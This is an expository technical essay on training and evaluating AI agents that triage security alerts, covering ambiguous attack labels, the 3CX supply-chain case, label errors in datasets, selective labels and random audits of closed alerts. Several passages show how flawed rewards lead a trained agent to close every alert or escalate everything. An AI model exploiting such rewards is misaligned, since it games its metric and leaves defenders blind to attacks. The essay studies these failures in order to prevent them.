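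The order of the queue is therefore critical when capacity is short. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model for security data, tested triage in which the model could select only 25% of alert groups. Its selection included 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. A random selection of the same size would have included about a quarter of them, and a simple ranking by alert counts included 42.4%. The model saw only the alerts' signatures and rough counts, so the result doesn't rule out better performance with more context.

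A reward that scores each verdict separately can approximate a daily limit of K escalations if C is raised during training when the policy escalates more than K alerts a day and lowered when it escalates fewer. This keeps the average workload near the limit, but it doesn't prevent an overload on a particular day.

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, instead cap the share of escalated alerts that are harmless, at 10% in the strictest case. They tested three methods, one of them trained by reinforcement learning, on 74,909 labeled alerts from a telecommunications company. When each method selected its 32 highest-ranked groups of similar alerts, all three met the cap, and the reinforcement-learning policy selected no harmless alerts. But half the alerts in the test were real threats, which makes a low harmless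 share much easier to achieve. The result also depended on grouping the alerts, since 50.3% of the policy's top 10,487 individual alerts were harmless, about the same share as in the whole dataset. They consider groups the more valid unit because many alerts had identical features and therefore identical scores.

This cap doesn't limit workload by itself. Ten escalations with one false alarm satisfy it, and so do 10,000 with 1,000 false alarms. It can also rule out escalations that the cost rule would require. If a miss is as bad as a thousand false alarms, an alert with a 1% chance of being real is worth an analyst's time, but a queue of such alerts would be 99% false alarms. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend accepting lower precision to escalate more alerts when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. They want SOC managers to set the error costs explicitly and revise them every quarter.

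A cap on the share of selected alerts that are harmless also becomes harder to meet as attacks become rarer. The researchers applied one of their detectors to a government health agency without retraining it. From November 2025 to January 2026, the share of all alerts that were real threats fell from 80.5% to 55.5%, and the share of the detector's selected alerts that were harmless rose from 27% to 49%.

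## Deciding what counts as an attack

The costs C and M only make sense once someone has decided which alerts belong to attacks. That decision can be hard even when the facts are clear. Suppose an investigation finds that the 3:12 login was made by a hired security tester who broke into the account at the company's request. One labeler might mark the alert as an attack and another as harmless, and the agent will learn whichever label goes into the answer key.

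### Activity that fits neither label

| Activity | Reason to label it an attack | Reason to label it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger guesses passwords and fails | Somebody was trying to break in | There is nothing to contain |
| Hired testers break in | The logs match those of a real intrusion | The company authorized it |
| An employee sends customer records to a personal account | The data left the company against its rules | The employee had access and may only have wanted to work at home |
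| An administrator deletes old security logs | Intruders do this to hide their tracks | It is routine maintenance |
| A trusted supplier's update turns out months later to contain malware | It was an attack from the start | Nobody had the evidence at the time |

Counting failed attempts as attacks can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, it raises the share from one in 13,000 to 27%. A SOC that wants its agent to find intruders might label failed attempts harmless, while one that blocks hostile addresses might want to hear about all of them. An agent trained on the first SOC's labels would score very poorly on the second's, even if it read every log correctly.

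Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break in, use many of the same tools as criminals. Often the only difference is a contract that the agent never sees. If labelers mark the testers' activity as harmless, training rewards the agent for closing alerts on those tools, which helps the next intruder who uses them. "Attack" is probably the safer label for triage, since companies often commission a test to find out whether their defenders notice. It may be the wrong label for containment, because the testers' machines don't need to be cut off.

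The case of the employee turns partly on intention, which no log records.

Microsoft calls the administrator's case a "benign positive", meaning activity that is suspicious but expected. This is much the same as a benign trigger, and it still counts as a false alarm here. An analyst who closes an incident in Microsoft Sentinel can classify it as a true positive, a benign positive, a false positive or undetermined. GUIDE, a dataset that Freitas and Gharib released with their work on guided response, contains about a million real incidents graded as true, benign or false positives.

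Developers who train an agent to give only two verdicts have to count benign positives as either false positives or true positives. If they count them as false positives, the agent learns to close alerts on administrative work, including work that an intruder does from a stolen administrator's account. If they count them as true positives because the rule was right, the agent learns to send alerts about routine maintenance to analysts.

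Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found such cases while building AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios made of operating-system logs, for *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. About half the scenarios come from OpTC, a large public collection of logs that DARPA sponsored. In a part of OpTC that its distributors had marked as benign, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a script named DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat with full system privileges. At least four of the five language models in the study classified this as an attack.

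The researchers examined all 19 false alarms that four or more models had raised. They judged four of these hard to label without outside information because they involved activity such as switching off system integrity checks or changing Outlook's anti-spam settings. They kept the official "benign" label for all four but acknowledged that some security teams might treat the activity differently. Models therefore lost points for escalating these cases, even though a careful analyst might have done the same.

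### Unusual, malicious and forbidden

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag deviations were rarely used in practice, despite their popularity in research. One reason they give is that unusual activity isn't necessarily malicious, since networks often produce strange but harmless traffic. An operator who learns only that a machine's web traffic doesn't match its normal profile still has to find out what that means, a problem they call the semantic gap.

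Sommer and Paxson also argue that the line between acceptable and unacceptable activity depends on each site's policy. A company may ban what a university allows, and departments of one organization may differ. Many policies are also vague. For example, a site might tolerate file sharing as long as nobody distributes inappropriate content and the volume stays "below the radar". A detector can easily recognize file sharing, but to report a violation it would also need that site's definition of inappropriate content and its volume limit.

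The argument about detectors also applies to labels. If two sites label the same upload differently and developers pool their data, the agent trains on nearly identical alerts with opposite labels. It will learn some average of the two sites' rules, which may suit neither.

Language models weaken one part of the argument, because a developer can put the site's rules into the prompt. AuditBench offers some evidence that this helps. The researchers wrote a second version of their prompts that described suspicious behavior more precisely and listed what they considered harmless, such as temporary files in the data-theft task. On that task, GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.12 to 0.62. On plain triage, where they had found nothing to clarify, it stayed at 0.48. The test favored the new prompts, since the researchers had refined them by looking at errors on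 some of the same scenarios. The new prompts also differed in other ways.

The models' mistakes also looked much like the ones Sommer and Paxson warned about. In 18 of the 19 common false alarms, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. GPT-5 mini, for instance, treated a script called invis.vbs as a sign of password theft. The name is odd, but DARPA's records list the activity as benign. All five models are now old, and newer ones may put less weight on names.

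### The 3CX alerts in March 2023

3CX makes telephone software for more than 600,000 organizations. On March 21 and 22, 2023, security products began to flag its Windows desktop application, according to Huntress' *Contextualizing Events & Enabling Defense*. The alerts were correct because intruders had reached the servers 3CX used to build the application and had hidden malware in official releases. Security companies announced the compromise on March 29, and 3CX confirmed it the next day.

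During the intervening week, many customers thought the alerts were false alarms. Sophos (2023) dates users' first discussion of "potential false-positive detections" to March 22. Fortinet reports that many organizations told their security tools to make an exception for the application. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes customers who overrode its product's block. Although the article promotes that product, it includes the unflattering admission that the company's own researchers took almost a day to work out what the product had detected.

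The customers had reasons for their verdict, since the application came from a trusted supplier and still worked as a telephone. SentinelOne (2023) found that the intruders had obtained a certificate to sign the malicious files. Sophos found that the malware waited seven to 28 days before it contacted GitHub to download its next component, so an investigator who searched for that connection during the wait would have found nothing.

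Risky Biz News accuses 3CX of repeatedly calling the detections false positives without investigating further. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, gave a different account in an interview summarized in SC Media's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*. He said the company didn't act on the warning immediately because it received so many. He also said that when it checked VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, none of them flagged the application. If Galea is right, 3CX did make a check, but it was a weak one, because VirusTotal mainly examines files and the early detections concerned what the application did on running machines. Risky Biz News points out that four or five security vendors had seen the same thing, which should have counted for more.

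Not everyone who made an exception believed the application was safe. The first alerts came with little explanation, and Huntress attributes the exceptions to customers' need to keep their phones working. A developer who later used these exceptions as labels would record alerts as "harmless" even when customers had only decided that they couldn't do without their phones.

If the developer had fixed the labels on March 28, closing a 3CX alert would have earned the reward and escalating it would have earned nothing. Two days later, the same logs supported the opposite label. Waiting a week would have been enough here, but the intrusion that led to this one took far longer to surface. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* traces the 3CX intrusion to X_Trader, a discontinued trading program. In November 2021, hackers signed a compromised version of X_Trader, which then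 became available on its maker's website. Ninety-seven people downloaded it, the last in July 2022, and one was a 3CX employee whose work credentials the hackers stole. Google researchers reported in February 2022 that hackers had compromised the same website, but the researchers evidently didn't notice the compromised program. The public learned about the program in April 2023, so anyone who had labeled one of those downloads harmless would have had no public reason to reconsider for at least eight months.

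An alert can also be labeled a false positive because nobody followed up. In the 3CX support thread *False positive EDR System Alert*, about an alert from ESET's software, 3CX's representative marked the matter as a false positive because no updates had arrived and no one else had reported anything similar. The alert may well have been false, but the thread doesn't establish that, and the customer was asked to keep pursuing the question with ESET.

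### Errors in published datasets

Datasets of staged attacks contain labeling errors, even though labeling should be easier when researchers know what they did and when. The best-documented case is CICIDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a test network over five days in July 2017. It divides the traffic into flows, each a summary of one exchange between two machines, and labels every flow as benign or as a type of attack.

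Engelen and colleagues re-examined the dataset in 2021 and reconstructed or relabeled more than 20% of its traffic. That figure includes flows that the original software had assembled incorrectly, so it isn't a rate of label errors. They also gave many attack flows without a malicious payload a separate label, "attempted", so part of their correction was a decision about the first case in the table above. Lanvin and colleagues later found attacks that the dataset's creators had carried out but hadn't labeled correctly. They showed that such errors substantially change measured detection performance, as *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes.

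The problems extend beyond one dataset. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists labeling issues, duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps among the errors users reported in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes corrupted attack samples in CICIDS2017 and cites studies that reported over 94% accuracy on datasets such as this one. A model may score well on a flawed dataset only because it has learned the flaws.

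Even the corrected release needs cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from it. Of the remaining 1.7 million flows, 36 came from the infiltration attack and 11 from Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory. The study excluded both groups from its experiments. One wrong label among the 11 Heartbleed flows would be an error rate of 9%.

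Newer benchmarks for language-model agents involve more careful checks of individual attacks. For AuditBench, three researchers read DARPA's official account of the OpTC attacks and found that its timestamps often differed from those in the logs by seconds, so they searched for each attack by up to eight identifiers, such as file names, process numbers and network addresses. Two researchers then drew a graph of the activity in each scenario and checked that it contained the pattern that defined the attack.

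The harmless scenarios rest on less evidence. For five of them, the researchers picked random moments on machines that the official account doesn't connect with any attack. Another five are alerts that an existing detector raised before the first day of the attacks. Both choices are reasonable on a test network, but on a company's network the absence of a documented attack would prove much less.

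Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) deal with the same problem in *DiagChain* by stating what they don't know. In their benchmark, agents reconstruct attacks step by step from 12,833 records. The answer key cites 1,533 of these records as evidence of the attacks, and the researchers describe the other 11,300 as "not necessarily benign". One author checked every step in the key against the source logs and found nothing to correct. Nobody labeled the records independently, so there is no figure for agreement between labelers.

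*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* takes its answer key from public write-ups of training exercises, which were checked by hand. Some questions also had to be rewritten because they gave the answer away. Asking which address carried out the port scan reveals that a port scan took place, so the model was first asked whether there was any evidence of one.

### How far analysts agree

AuditBench does include a measure of agreement, though it concerns the quality of explanations rather than whether something was an attack. Two researchers rated 30 of the models' explanations from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.409. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

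kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters even more when attacks are rare. Suppose two analysts each label one in 1,000 alerts as an attack, chosen at random. They will agree on 99.8% of alerts, nearly all of which both call harmless, but their kappa will be zero. So 99% agreement between a SOC's analysts is little evidence that they agree on which alerts are attacks.

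Research teams can disagree on a much larger scale when they use different definitions. Moon and colleagues, for example, compared the lists of attack nodes from two projects whose definitions differed.

### How label errors change the reward

Let a be the share of harmless alerts that labelers mark as attacks, and b the share of attacks that they mark as harmless. (The letters now describe the labels, where earlier they described a verifier's treatment of good and bad responses.) Consider a group of similar alerts whose true probability of being an attack is p. The share that carries an "attack" label is

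a × (1 − p) + (1 − b) × p = a + (1 − a − b) × p

The factor 1 − a − b is Youden's J for the labelers. An agent trained on these labels responds to the labeled share because it has no access to p.

Now suppose the penalty for a miss is a thousand times the penalty for a false alarm, C, so the agent should escalate when p is above about 0.001. Let a be 0.01, and take a kind of alert that is never an attack. Labelers still mark 1% of these alerts as attacks. Under those labels, the average penalty is 0.99 × C for escalating one and 0.01 × 1,000 × C, or 10 × C, for closing it. Closing a harmless alert is therefore penalized about ten times as much as escalating it. As long as J is positive, the reward favors escalation even more strongly for more suspicious alerts, so the agent learns to escalate everything.

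More generally, if t is the threshold the developers intended, the agent will escalate when

p > (t − a) / (1 − a − b)

| Intended threshold t | a | b | Threshold the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | None: it escalates everything |

Mislabeling 1% of harmless alerts as attacks hardly matters when misses and false alarms are penalized equally. It becomes very harmful when developers penalize misses heavily, as they have good reason to do. Randomly mislabeling 10% of attacks as harmless has little effect in either case.

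If developers know how often harmless alerts are labeled attacks (a) and how often attacks are labeled harmless (b), they can in principle correct for these errors. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, alerts at the intended threshold are labeled attacks 1.089% of the time, so a miss should count as much as about 91 false alarms instead of 1,000. But the agent then has to distinguish these alerts from harmless ones, which are labeled attacks 1% of the time. That takes roughly 100,000 labeled examples of each kind for a difference of two standard errors. A 9% error in the developers' estimate of a would be about as large as the difference between the two rates.

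All this assumes that the training method preserves the ratio between the penalties for missed attacks and false alarms. Basic GRPO follows the majority label within each group of alerts that the policy can't tell apart, so it would tend to close these alerts instead. The label errors would then do less damage, but only because the developers' preference for catching attacks had already been lost in training.

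Errors concentrated on one type of attack affect the reward differently. If labelers never recognize the type, b is 1 for those alerts, so the reward always favors closing them, and collecting more labels of the same kind only reinforces that behavior. The average b can hide this. Suppose there are ten equally common types of attack, and labelers always recognize nine of them but never the tenth. The overall b is 0.1, the same as in the table, yet the agent learns to close alerts for the tenth type.

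When attacks are rare, the labels themselves are unreliable. Suppose one alert in 1,000 belongs to an attack, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 as before. The labels for 100,000 alerts would then be as follows.

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled "attack" | 90 | 999 |
| Labeled "harmless" | 10 | 98,901 |

The labelers are right 99% of the time, but 999 of their 1,089 "attack" labels, or 92%, are wrong. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, with labelers in place of detectors. If the training data were balanced, half the examples would be labeled "attack", and most of those would be harmless. In testing, an agent that escalated exactly the 100 real attacks would match only 90 of the 1,089 "attack" labels, so its measured recall would be 8%.

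### Repairing the labels

Several labelers can reduce random errors. If three people label each alert independently and the majority decides, a falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003 and b from 0.1 to 0.028. The share of "attack" labels that are wrong drops from 92% to 23%, and the reward no longer favors escalating everything. It would take much less work to have a second person check only the 1,089 alerts that the first marked as attacks, and to keep the "attack" label when both agree. About 91 "attack" labels would remain, ten of them wrong, but 19 of the 100 attacks would be labeled "harmless", up from ten.

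Extra labelers help far less when they are likely to make the same mistake for the same reasons. Three analysts who examined the 3CX application on March 22 would all have seen a signed program from a trusted supplier, and might well have agreed on the wrong label. Developers need to be able to revise labels in such cases. If they store the date and evidence with each label, then after the disclosure they can search for every 3CX alert and correct the whole group, but they can't correct labels for attacks that nobody discovers.

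With an "uncertain" class, labelers don't have to guess. Developers can leave uncertain alerts out of the reward, so the agent isn't penalized for activity like the four ambiguous cases in AuditBench. But the agent then misses training on some of the hardest alerts, and a test that omits them will be easier than the job. The AuditBench researchers deliberately kept ambiguous activity out of the 25 scenarios they staged. This makes the labels in that half more trustworthy, but it also makes the scenarios less like a SOC's daily work.

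Labels also need to reflect whether traffic was part of an attack. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) examined CIDDS-001, a dataset whose creators labeled all traffic from an external server's two standard web ports "unknown" or "suspicious" without being certain whether it belonged to an attack. Two models trained on those labels scored nearly 100%, which the paper describes as abnormal and a probable sign of overfitting. Labels that follow a port number are easy to predict, even if they reveal little about attacks. Scores were lower but more believable on a second set of labels, which recorded the attacks the creators had carried out.

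Letting the agent answer "uncertain" has limited benefit. If that answer sends the alert to an analyst, it takes as much analyst time as an escalation. In AuditBench, the models graded activity as low, medium or high in suspicion, and only "high" counted as calling it an attack. Counting "medium" as well made most models' results worse on almost every task. False alarms increased, while recall often stayed the same because these models had graded most of the attacks they missed as "low".

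A third remedy is to score the evidence an agent cites as well as its verdict, because an agent can easily reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In AuditBench's triage task, an agent earns credit for an attack if it flags any part of the scenario's logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks from the OpTC data this way, but it also flagged 116 of the 145 harmless portions. The researchers had a language model score each explanation of a correctly identified attack against a description of what had happened. Triage explanations averaged 3.79 out of 5, the lowest of the four tasks.

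Liu and colleagues make the check more mechanical by requiring agents to cite specific records for each step of an attack. A program compares the citations with the answer key, and separate scores distinguish evidence the agent never found from evidence it found and didn't use. GPT-5.5, for example, came across 84.5% of the relevant evidence on average but cited only 61.9% of it in the steps of its final account, a difference that a verdict alone would have hidden. A human reviewer can also inspect the citations when the agent and the label disagree, which could expose a wrong label.

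However, scoring evidence inherits the gaps in the answer key. An agent may lose points for citing a record that belongs to the attack if that record is among the 11,300 that the key leaves uncited. The method also suits escalations better than closures, because the key contains evidence of attacks but no evidence that an alert is harmless. For some of the ambiguous cases, developers could ask the agent for that evidence. An agent that closes an alert on a penetration test could cite the testing agreement, and one that closes the alert on deleted logs could cite the maintenance schedule. A reviewer can check either document in a minute. But many harmless alerts have no such document, and an attacker could still be using a stolen administrator's account during scheduled maintenance.

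## Outcomes that the agent's own decisions hide

A reviewer can correct a wrong label only by reopening the alert, and most closed alerts stay closed. If a thief made the 3:12 login and the agent closes the alert, the SOC has no record of an attack or of a mistake. If the agent instead isolates the laptop and nothing more happens, the SOC can't tell whether the agent stopped a thief or locked out an employee with a new computer. Coding agents have neither problem, because a test suite runs on every program they submit, and running the tests doesn't remove the evidence of whether the program works.

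### Labels that exist only for escalated alerts

Lakkaraju and colleagues analyzed this kind of gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample of all cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

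recorded label = Z × true label

Z is 1 if the earlier decision revealed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. In triage, the true label is 1 for an attack, and Z is 1 when the agent escalates. A closed alert therefore has a recorded label of 0 whether or not it was an attack.

Suppose developers give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's verdict matches the recorded label. Closing an alert always earns the reward, because it sets the recorded label to 0, while escalating earns it only if the alert is real. The best policy under this reward is therefore to close every alert. Developers can avoid this by training only on alerts that somebody investigated, but those alerts already looked suspicious to an earlier agent or analyst. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data come from the same decision system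 that people want to improve. An agent that learns to close more alerts also leaves fewer investigated alerts for training its successor.

The choice of which alerts to investigate may also depend on facts that nobody recorded. An analyst might reopen an alert about an employee's second laptop because she mentioned that she doesn't own one. The logs given to a model wouldn't explain why that alert was labeled and a similar one wasn't. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives a range of possible results for certain measures of error. A single estimate requires two assumptions: among alerts with the same recorded features, whether an alert is investigated must be unrelated to its true label, and every kind of alert must have some chance of being investigated.

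### Recall measured on investigated alerts

Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes in a study of heart disease. It arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a definitive examination, and the result of the test being evaluated influences that selection. Begg and Greenes analyzed it in 1983.

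The table shows the same bias in a SOC that receives 100,000 alerts. The agent escalates 1,000, and analysts investigate all of those and a random tenth of the closed alerts.

| | Alerts | Investigated | Attacks found | Attacks present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Closed | 99,000 | 9,900 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,900 | 64 | 100 |

Recall is 60 out of 64, or 94%, when computed only from investigated alerts, but true recall is 60%. If the analysts had investigated no closed alerts, recall would have appeared to be 100%.

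*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan's recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%.

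Begg and Greenes's correction applies the proportions found among verified patients to unverified patients with the same test result. That gives about 67 sick patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 with normal ones (400 × 5/40), so the corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%, because healthy patients with normal scans rarely had biopsies. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes versions of the correction that handle several screening tests at once, which would suit a SOC where several detection rules influence who investigates what.

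The corrected figure can depend on a few cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one sick patient instead of two among the 40 with normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because its definitive examinations found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

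### How one-sided feedback slows learning

Missing labels also make it harder to improve an agent. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a learner that finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts the item, just as someone has to bite an apple to learn whether it is rotten. Similarly, a triage agent finds out whether an alert was a real attack only if it escalates the alert.

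*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical example that applies easily to alerts. Suppose exactly one kind of alert is an attack, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can close everything until its first mistake shows it the answer. With feedback only on escalations, it could repeat that mistake forever, so it has to escalate some alerts that look harmless, and its expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of alerts. If instead exactly one kind of alert is harmless, the learner can escalate everything until a single false alarm reveals the exception. One-sided feedback is therefore much more damaging when attacks are the exception, as they are in a SOC.

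Long and colleagues proved a general limit, which Raman and colleagues state as

expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2 × √(T × M₋)

T is the number of alerts. M₊ and M₋ are the maximum numbers of false alarms and misses, respectively, that a particular learner would make with full feedback.

The square root comes from a trade-off. If the learner escalates a random share ε of the alerts it would otherwise close, it makes up to εT more needless escalations. Each of the M₋ misses can now recur about 1/ε times before a random escalation reveals it, for a total of about M₋/ε misses. The sum of needless escalations and misses is lowest when ε is √(M₋/T). With a million alerts and M₋ = 4, the learner should escalate 0.2% of apparently harmless alerts at random, which leads to about 2,000 needless escalations and 2,000 misses. If a miss is as bad as a thousand needless escalations, the best share rises to about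 6.3%, with about 63 misses and 63,000 needless escalations.

The limit covers the worst possible sequence of alerts, so a real agent may do better. But it assumes that investigations give the right answer immediately and that some rule available to the learner classifies every alert correctly. Raman and colleagues showed that when labels are noisy, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule still grows roughly with the square root of T.

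Random escalation isn't strictly necessary for learning. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) built the first widely applicable learner for this setting that makes no random choices. But random escalation also lets a SOC estimate what it missed.

### Auditing a random share of closures

An audit of closed alerts works as follows.

1. When the agent closes an alert, the system assigns it a probability of selection, π, and stores that number with the alert and its evidence.
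2. A random draw decides whether the alert goes to an analyst. Nobody may replace it with one that looks more interesting.
3. The analyst investigates it as if it were new, without seeing the agent's verdict.
4. Each audited alert counts 1/π times. An alert with a 10% chance of selection represents ten closures.
5. The SOC adds these weights for every missed attack that the audit finds, then calculates recall:

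estimated recall = escalated attacks / (escalated attacks + sum of 1/π over the missed attacks found)

In the table above, four missed attacks with weights of ten represent 40, so the estimate is 60 out of 100, which matches the true figure. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. It works because each missed attack has probability π of being audited and adds 1/π to the sum if it is, so it adds 1 on average. This holds even if the agent or the analysts know things that the logs don't contain, because only the random draw determines what is audited.

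Reopening a sample of closed alerts to look for missed attacks fails if some alerts have no chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this often happens when people choose the cases, because those that experts find very easy to assign to the unlabeled class never enter the data. A SOC that reopens only doubtful closures will learn nothing about attacks that everyone judges harmless.

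The estimate is right on average, but a single audit can be far off. If an audit finds four missed attacks, the 95% interval for the total number missed runs from about 11 to 102, so recall could be between 37% and 85%.

Developers can also train on the audited alerts, because each label describes the alert itself and can be used to score any new response to it. Under basic GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a weight applied beforehand, so developers have to apply the weight after the division or repeat the alert in the training data.

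### Ten minutes an audit

An audit that finds no missed attacks doesn't show that there are none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule, credited to Hanley. If an event hasn't occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The 3 arises because, if misses occur at rate p, the chance of finding none in n audited cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

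To show that fewer than one closure in 10,000 is a missed attack, a SOC therefore needs about 30,000 audits with no misses. At ten minutes each, the audits take 5,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for three analysts. At one hour per alert, as Khanna and colleagues estimated, they take 30,000 hours. If the audits find one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n and the SOC needs roughly 47,000 audits.

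A limit of one missed attack alert per 10,000 closures may also be too weak. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, about one alert in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack, so an agent that closed every alert would meet that limit. To show that an agent there misses no more than a tenth of attack alerts, the center would have to lower the limit to about one in 130,000 closures. That would take about 390,000 audits that find no missed attacks, or 65,000 hours.

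Random audits are also much better at finding attacks that trigger many alerts than attacks that trigger few. If an agent had closed every alert at the center and analysts had audited a random 1% of them, they would almost certainly have selected at least one of the 1,101 alerts from the database attack. They would have had about an 11% chance of selecting any of the 12 alerts from the second attack, and a 1% chance of selecting the single alert from the third.

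*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that with simple random sampling, the number of labels needed to estimate recall to a given precision is inversely proportional to the base rate. The paper's method needs fewer labels because it samples likely attacks more often and weights the results. Suppose the agent in the earlier table also reports how sure it is of each closure, and most of its misses are among the closures it is less sure of.

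| Closures | Alerts | Missed attacks | Audits at a uniform 10% | Audits by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 9,000 | 36 | 900 | 4,500 (50%) |
| Confident | 90,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 5,400 (6%) |

With 9,900 audits, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 19 when sampling is uniform and 10 when sampling favors riskier alerts. Uniform sampling would need about 28,500 audits to be as precise.

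The saving depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes. If the 36 attacks were among the confident closures instead, the standard error would be about 24, worse than with uniform sampling. The estimate would still be right on average, because every closure could be selected. If the SOC had skipped the confident closures in that case, it would have expected to find only the four doubtful misses and put recall at 94%. Even with good scores, finding no attacks in 5,400 audits of the confident group would be consistent with as many as 50 missed attacks among its 90,000 alerts.

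In Marchant and Rubinstein's experiments, a method that updated its sampling as labels arrived matched or beat the alternatives on all but one of seven datasets, including one on credit card fraud. On a set of product records where one class outnumbered the other by 1,075 to 1, simple random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favored likely positives. The experiments treated every label as correct, but an analyst's label may be wrong.

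A SOC needs to test an agent's stated confidence before using it to divide closures into groups. Tsegai and colleagues instruct their judging agent to give a confidence of 0.8 or more only when evidence directly supports the verdict, and 0.5 to 0.7 when the evidence is thin. These scores would be a natural way to group closures, provided that they vary. Stated confidence did not vary in Canale's small models.

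### Waiting for intruders to surface

Waiting to see whether a closed alert leads to an incident takes less work, but it can take months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on investigations that Google's security company Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also 122 days for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

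If a SOC labeled a closure harmless after two quiet weeks, about half of the intrusions in Mandiant's sample would still be undetected. About half of the espionage cases would still be undetected after four months. These figures also have a selective labels problem, because an intrusion that nobody has found has no known duration. In 48% of the investigations, the organization didn't find the first evidence of the attack on its own, so many of these labels depend on an outsider notifying it.

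Evidence can also be lost while the SOC waits. Kutscher notes that an organization that keeps logs for a standard 90 days would be unable to see how a BRICKSTORM intrusion began. Auditing promptly avoids this problem, but the SOC still has to recheck its stored cases when researchers publish new signs of an attack, as they did with 3CX.

### Auditors who see the agent's verdict

The calculations so far assume that an auditor recognizes every missed attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how an agent's verdict affects analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of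 AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some by changing its verdict on malicious emails to "not malicious" and attaching a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% for the control group. False "malicious" verdicts had little effect. Analysts accepted them 54% of the time, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unprompted, a difference that could easily be chance.

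Each analyst saw only one falsely cleared email, and the real agent's misses might be harder or easier to spot than these artificial ones. The group that saw verdicts had also read that "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct, which gave them a reason to trust those verdicts. Still, the 29-percentage-point difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and supports the product's practice of closing them without review. That is reasonable if the aim is to save analysts' time, but without any review, nobody would learn how many attacks the agent had cleared. The result is therefore also a reason to hide the agent's verdict from auditors. If auditors miss a share m of the attacks they examine, the limit of 3/n becomes 3 / (n × (1 − m)). With Bono's rates, the number of audits needed rises from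 30,000 to about 36,000 if auditors can't see the verdict and about 56,000 if they can.

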